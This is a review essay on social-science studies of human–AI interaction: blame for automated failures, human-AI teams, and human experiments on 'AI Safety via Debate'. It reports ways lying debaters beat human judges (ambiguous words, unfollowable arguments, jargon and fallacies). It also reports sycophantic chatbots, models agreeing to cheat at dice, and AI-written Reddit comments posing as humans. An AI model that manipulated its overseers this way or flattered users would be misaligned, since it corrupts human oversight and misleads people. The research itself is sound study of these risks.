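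Chatbots may also weaken the objection that a machine can't treat someone as an individual. By the end of the three-week study, users of a sycophantic chatbot had almost no preference for a human when seeking personal advice, though Qin and colleagues' analysis would suggest a clear one. People who are willing to ask a chatbot for advice may not follow it, however.

### Does a person improve on the machine's answer?

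Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. If people knew when to rely on a machine, the two together should do better than either alone.

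People and the AI together did better than either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but they did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The table shows the share of correct answers in two tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues use as examples.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

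In more than 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence level made no significant difference on average.

Models have become much stronger since mid-2023, so a person's corrections could now do harm on more tasks. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, someone overrules the AI in ten cases out of 100. If the AI is right 73 times, the person improves the result by catching six of its 27 mistakes, even though the other four changes make correct answers wrong. If the AI is right 95 times, even someone who catches all five mistakes also makes five correct answers wrong, so the result is no better. As the AI improves, the person has to overrule it less often while staying alert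 for rare mistakes.

The average may also reflect how researchers arranged the work more than what people and AI can achieve together. Only three of the experiments divided the task in advance, giving some parts to the person and others to the AI. Combinations did significantly better when people were creating something, such as text or images, than when they were choosing between options, although the gain in creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

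People and machines can also pool their answers without giving one person the last word. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. A doctor who is less accurate than the model can therefore still improve the group's diagnosis. The benefit would probably shrink if doctors read the model's answer before giving their own, because they might repeat its mistakes.

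### Managers who pick a winner

People may also judge a decision-maker by whether the decision favored them. Cui and Yasseri (2025), in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, studied this with 556 Americans, who worked online in teams of three to identify a robber among five cartoon suspects. The researchers told each team that it had a human or AI manager, who was male, female or of unspecified gender and would give the best player an extra £0.50. In fact there was no manager, and the winner was chosen at random.

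Before the task, participants generally rated human managers above AI ones, and gender made little difference. Afterwards, winners thought their manager more trustworthy, competent and fair than before, while losers generally thought their manager less so. Winners gave male managers the highest ratings. Losers lowered their ratings most for AI managers presented as female.

The puzzle had no obvious right answer, so losers could easily believe they deserved the award. Those who thought they had contributed more than their teammates judged the manager more harshly. This explains why losing mattered, but not why the manager's gender did. Cui and Yasseri suggest that gender mattered because doubts about AI decisions combined with a stereotype that men make better leaders. Perhaps disappointed players look for a fault in the manager and, because of the stereotype, find one more readily in a female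 manager. The experiment did not test either explanation.

The finding about female AI managers needs to be replicated. Losers' ratings fell by different amounts under different managers, but the differences were statistically significant only among men, and with six kinds of manager, only about 30 men would have lost under each. But the managers all chose at random, so any real difference must come from how the researchers presented them. If the result holds up, a company that gives its scheduling program a woman's name could make staff judge the same bad shift more harshly.

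### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

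One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured the plane's speed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot could not work, and the controls switched to a mode in which the computer no longer prevented a stall. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep it up. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to point the nose down.

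At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped sounding the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right move, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Like the users of Suchman's photocopier, the pilots got a misleading response to what they had done. At one point, one pilot was pushing his control forward while another pulled his back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

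American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave less attention to Airbus, which knew about the problem with the tubes and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also blames the way authorities certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet pilots who spend most of their time monitoring an autopilot get less practice at flying by hand. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (Work in Progress, 2017) also attributes the disaster to interactions between the pilots and the technology, which turned a fairly minor problem into a catastrophe.

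The pilots were not blameless, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to react. But she argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of control. The same mismatch can lead to criminal charges. In 2018, a self-driving Uber killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that the safety driver was the one charged with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. However, the driver had reportedly been watching a video.

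Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, which the *New York Times* attributed in a headline to a "computer mistake". Elish mentions that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer when the story came out. She chose her cases to explain the idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed.

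### Do people blame the machine or the person beside it?

Whether people blame a machine more than a person depends on how the two are compared. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. In another, a person and an automated system shared the driving, and when both made a mistake, people blamed the automated system less. So Tsvetkova and colleagues' finding that people judge machines' mistakes more harshly may not contradict Elish, though it seems to imply that the operator would be blamed less.

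People show a similar pattern when they judge work shared with an AI. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people to imagine that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and that it was unclear which member had caused it. On a 100-point scale, participants rated a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. They did so even when they imagined being that employee. The reason appears to be that they saw the AI as less free to act on its own.

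People can therefore judge an AI's mistake harshly and still hold the person working with it more responsible than if they had worked with a human colleague. This supports Elish's idea when applied to shared work, though the cases were imaginary and the researchers did not register their plans in advance.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and chose how to deal with emergencies such as bad weather. An AI system let them choose from six, four or two actions, or gave them only one. People with a single option made better decisions than the others but felt less responsible for a crash. People with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

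However, the researchers had set up the final emergency so that the drone would crash whatever people did. Those who were given a choice still felt more responsible than those who weren't. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such "pseudo-choices". The home-care agency's form could work the same way. If a carer was allowed to fill it in but had no time, a missed visit looks like her fault.

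People may even blame the person who was harmed. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, and 36% of those whose answers passed the checks assigned some fault to the AI system. American law doesn't allow this, so the researchers then told everyone to divide the fault again without the AI. The table shows how three people who had started with the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript divided the fault the second time.

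| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave all of the AI's fault to the company. Juror B divided it among the others in proportion to their existing shares, and juror C moved fault from both the AI and the company to the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user received a larger share than before. Many of these people divided the fault proportionally, as juror B did, but in about a quarter of the answers the victim or user got more than a proportional share. Some of this may be reasonable, since the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the company played no part in causing the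 harm.

These percentages determine who pays. Suppose the leak cost the victim $100,000. In states that subtract the victim's own share of fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under juror A's answer and $75,000 under juror C's. If each party owed only its own share, under juror C's answer the company would pay $30,000 and the victim would have to collect the other $45,000 from a user who might not have it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the full amount they are owed from anyone at fault who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. If that rule applied to the company, the victim could collect all $75,000 from it, but would still lose the other $25,000.

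## Can social scientists change how AI is built?

Nguyen's jurors judged AI systems that had already done harm, but people also judge AI systems while companies are still building them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred.

Irving and Askell (2019), who both worked at OpenAI, concluded in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers have to test people as well as models. Their premise was that human values are too complex to write down as simple rules, so developers ask people many questions about which action or answer is better and train a system on the replies. But people have biases, lack specialist knowledge and run out of time, and the system learns their mistakes too. The problem grows as systems improve and take on harder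 questions, because fewer people will catch any wrong answers. Studying the software won't show engineers how people judge such answers, so somebody has to run experiments on people.

### People playing the machines

Irving and Askell concentrated on one proposed remedy, called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The user might not have thought of either point but can judge both. The hope is that a system that lies will lose because its opponent can expose the lie.

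Whether a debate helps depends on the judge. It should help someone who corrects a bias once somebody points it out, but a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed will reward whichever debater confirms it, and training will then produce more such arguments. Irving and Askell did not know which kind of judge most people are.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed that people play the machines, because AI systems could not yet debate a question in front of a human judge. In an informal trial, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, which the judge could not see, and one of them lied about it. At the end, each could reveal a single pixel, the only evidence that had to be true. The honest debater usually won by pinning the liar down to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But a judge could also catch a human liar by demanding a lot of details quickly, and that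 might not work on a machine.

In another trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a lay judge, who decided that the liar was telling the truth. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out. For the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions.

### What became of the programme

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company would hire social scientists to do this work full time. Later that year OpenAI had a team called "Reflection-Humans", and *Writeup*, by Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes its research. Barnes hired people to debate one another, and they found ways of winning that the theory had not predicted. One was to use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning only after hearing the reply. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano changed the rules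 to allow "cross-examination", in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, before the opponent could tell which meaning would be convenient.

Another winning tactic was to steer the debate into an argument so complicated that nobody could find the flaw in it. This problem remains unsolved. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving says that he and his colleagues published a theoretical solution, then found a mistake in the paper, which they were revising in early 2026. He also regrets that hardly anyone continued the work for several years after Barnes's experiments, and that he failed to get it started at DeepMind.

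Some experiments took place elsewhere. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a project that hired half of New York University's debating team to argue about stories the judges had not read. But according to AISI's *Cognitive Science*, this line of research did not use cross-examination, although Barnes and Christiano had proposed it three years earlier. One likely reason is that their method requires a saved copy of the debater, which is impossible with humans.

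The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and funds research on making them safe, has since revived the programme and widened it beyond debate. AISI wants researchers to find out, for example, whether people are better at judging AI answers after discussing them, and how to keep an inspector alert when nearly everything they see is harmless. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that people's values differ and conflict, so even a perfectly careful judge would not settle every question.

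### How well do people judge a debate?

Now that AI systems can debate, researchers can test the original idea directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each human judge chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

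The share of correct answers rose from 41% to 58%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the statement researchers had assigned it, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups that voted, with some votes counting more than others, did best after a debate, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

A judge who is wrong 42% of the time is still a poor source of training data, though these questions were deliberately hard. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after a debate but fell from 63% to 56% after they heard from a single adviser.

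Both comparisons favor debate, because the adviser had to defend a false claim about half the time. In ordinary use, a person just asks a model what it thinks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared other ways of helping human judges with this simpler arrangement and found no overall advantage. Its researchers knew of no published test in which any such method had beaten an open conversation with a current model. It is hard to improve on asking a model that is usually right. Debate would be most valuable when the model is wrong or misleading, so a test in which the model is nearly always right can't show much about debate's value in those cases.

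Judges also respond to how debaters argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, unnecessary length or a framing that stressed early information. Among 369 people, these tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, even though the evidence was the same. The researchers had kept only debates whose tricks worked on at least one of six language models, so the figure does not describe typical tricks. They could not show that any one of the four tricks worked by itself.

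None of the four tricks appealed to anger or fear. Irving and Askell had asked whether people judge better when debaters stick to calm, factual statements, and suggested that strong emotion might even help. An experimenter could test this by using the same detective stories and making one side indignant about the crime.

Some developers hope to avoid the limits of human judgement by having AI agents do much of the research on alignment. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and that people make systematic errors when judging them. The agents could therefore produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive anyone.

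### Are there human values to measure?

OpenAI named several useful fields, including experimental psychology, economics and law, but not anthropology or sociology. Irving and Askell wanted to measure people's values more accurately. Many anthropologists and sociologists would question that task, because they tend to doubt that there is one set of human values to measure.

In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder (2025) argues that values arise in what people do together, so developers can't learn them by asking individuals one question at a time. Gifts, for example, create bonds and obligations, so swapping presents of equal price has a purpose that someone looking only at the goods would miss. Schmer-Galunder also uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men made bets so large that they seemed irrational. Geertz concluded that the men cared more about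 status than money, so a system that learned only from their bets would misunderstand why they made them.

Suppose a company asks people to compare a calm and an angry reply to a man who refuses to share his catch of fish. Many raters would probably prefer the calm one. But on Ifaluk, where justified anger makes people share, the calm reply could suggest that he had done nothing wrong. Adding more raters from the same country would measure their preference more precisely, but it wouldn't reveal this difference.

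Schmer-Galunder is less fair in saying that AI researchers mistake people for rational individuals with stable preferences. Irving and Askell wrote that they did not expect people to have consistent values, that values vary between cultures, and that no learned model of those values would apply everywhere. Where people disagree, Irving and Askell wanted a system to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to wait while people discuss the matter further. However, they set groups aside and wrote mainly about a single person's values because that was hard enough. If Schmer-Galunder is right, this simplification removes the thing they wanted to study.

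The dispute also affects which methods researchers use. Sloane and Emanuel Moss argue in *AI's social sciences deficit* that technologists who want help with ethics or alignment should use the whole of social science, not only its quantitative methods. The debate trials support this, because a score of wins and losses would have shown that there was a problem but not what caused it. By paying attention to how people played, the researchers learned that a judge had misunderstood the question and that debaters could win by confusing everyone.

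A system can also do exactly what each user wants and still damage the way users treat one another. Shirado's steering assistance, for example, served each driver well but discouraged pairs from taking turns. Some philosophers want researchers to study such effects separately, as "social alignment".

Social alignment doesn't mean that more cooperation is always better. Drivers have fewer chances to be courteous at traffic lights than at junctions where they take turns, but a city may still prefer lights because they are safer. Experiments can show how a technology changes people's habits, but someone still has to decide which habits are worth keeping.

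### Training on something definite

Developers can fairly reply that they have to train a model on something. If a company refuses to choose between the calm reply and the angry one, the model's reply will depend on what happened to be in its training data. Schmer-Galunder says anthropology offers a different way of seeing the problem rather than technical fixes, which leaves the engineer with the same decision.

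*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) avoids the search for correct values by borrowing the idea of a principal from economics, where it means a person on whose behalf someone else acts. On this account, misalignment arises when developers give a system the wrong objectives or when the system and its principals have different information. This defines the problem more clearly, but someone still has to decide who the principals are. The home-care agency's scheduling program, for example, might meet all of the manager's goals without taking any account of the carers or the old man they wash.

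Another approach is to let the public write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. This gives engineers a text that people outside the company helped to write. It only partly answers the anthropologists, because participants voted on short, general statements. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be respectful, but they may disagree about whether it is respectful to tell a grieving widow that she is wrong. Asking groups to discuss particular cases would bring out more of these disagreements, though it would take longer. A group of Americans still couldn't represent the views of people on Ifaluk.

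### When does research change a system?

Facebook ignored an employee's warning about its ranking algorithm but later acted on the same concern. According to internal documents that The Washington Post described in 2021, the algorithm began in 2017 to count an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. The employee warned that this might favour posts that made people angry. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and stopped counting the angry face in September 2020, after which people used the site as much as before.

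Barnes's findings changed the rules of debate much faster. She worked with the people designing the method, and no product depended on it yet. At Facebook, researchers had to persuade managers to alter a system that already made money, and the 2017 warning lacked the measurements that data scientists later supplied. In both cases, researchers needed good evidence, access to the system and colleagues with the power to change it, and it helped if the change cost little.

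Research may have less effect when a harmful feature is also profitable. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) argue that the features that make a chatbot seem human also keep people using it. They think giving it a kinder, "safer" personality could add to the harm by deepening users' attachment. They want outside monitoring and limits on what companies can gain from attachment. Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the finding that sycophantic chatbots make people feel understood. Companies may not always profit from such features, though, since guilt-inducing goodbyes from chatbots made users more inclined to leave.

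### Data, consent and samples

Facebook's data scientists could measure the effect of the angry-face reaction because they worked there. Outsiders often have to study feeds through browser extensions or build their own. Crockett (2026) points out that commercial interests have always been in tension with the communal values of science, and thinks this is harder to ignore now that technology companies want to turn the production of knowledge into a product. A company that controls the data can also decide which questions researchers may study, even if it never interferes with their findings.

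Researchers can experiment on a company's users without asking the company, but this creates other problems. In 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some were written as if by trauma survivors. The forum's moderators and many users were furious when they found out, and the researchers decided not to publish the results. The secrecy had a scientific purpose, because people treat a partner differently when they know it is a machine. But the users had not agreed to take part, and anyone who had confided in an invented survivor had good reason to feel wronged. Asking people for consent in advance would be fairer, as it would be with bots that pass as human.

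Many of the experiments also recruit similar people. Liu's judges, for example, had to be fluent in English and have an account with an online research company. This can produce misleading results. In the trust game, the tendency to exploit cooperative machines was much weaker in Japan than in the United States.

Findings about a particular model can be out of date within months. Irving and Askell thought research on people would last longer: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This is probably true of basic limits such as short attention. But how people treat machines may change with experience, as the different results of the politeness experiment in the 1990s and in 2022 suggest. Researchers may therefore need to repeat studies of people too, though less often than studies of models.

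### Can language models replace human subjects?

A language model can answer a questionnaire in seconds, costs little and does not get bored. Nelson (2026) writes in *Field Theory* that such tools may transform or upend how social scientists do research. If models reliably answered as people do, researchers could also run experiments that are too slow, expensive or cruel to run on people.

So far, models often fail to match people when researchers give both similar tasks. Carro and colleagues used several models as judges and tried different ways of giving them mistaken initial beliefs. Debate helped people, but in most settings it did not help the models as much. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. A researcher who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned a method that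 works on people. The comparison is not entirely fair because both models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve, but their prior knowledge is also a reason not to use them in place of people who don't know the answers.

Other experiments show larger differences. When asked to cheat at dice, models usually obeyed, while most people refused. The minority needed to overturn a naming convention could be much smaller or much larger among agents than among people. Models also differ from one another, so no simple correction would turn such results into a prediction about people.

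Liu and colleagues used models more cautiously. They tried each debate on six models, kept the debates that seemed likely to influence a judge, and then ran the real experiment on people. If the kept debates didn't influence people, the human results would show it. But no people saw the discarded debates, so we can't tell from the study how well the models chose. Showing some of the discarded debates to human judges as well would reveal whether the models had predicted which tricks work on people.
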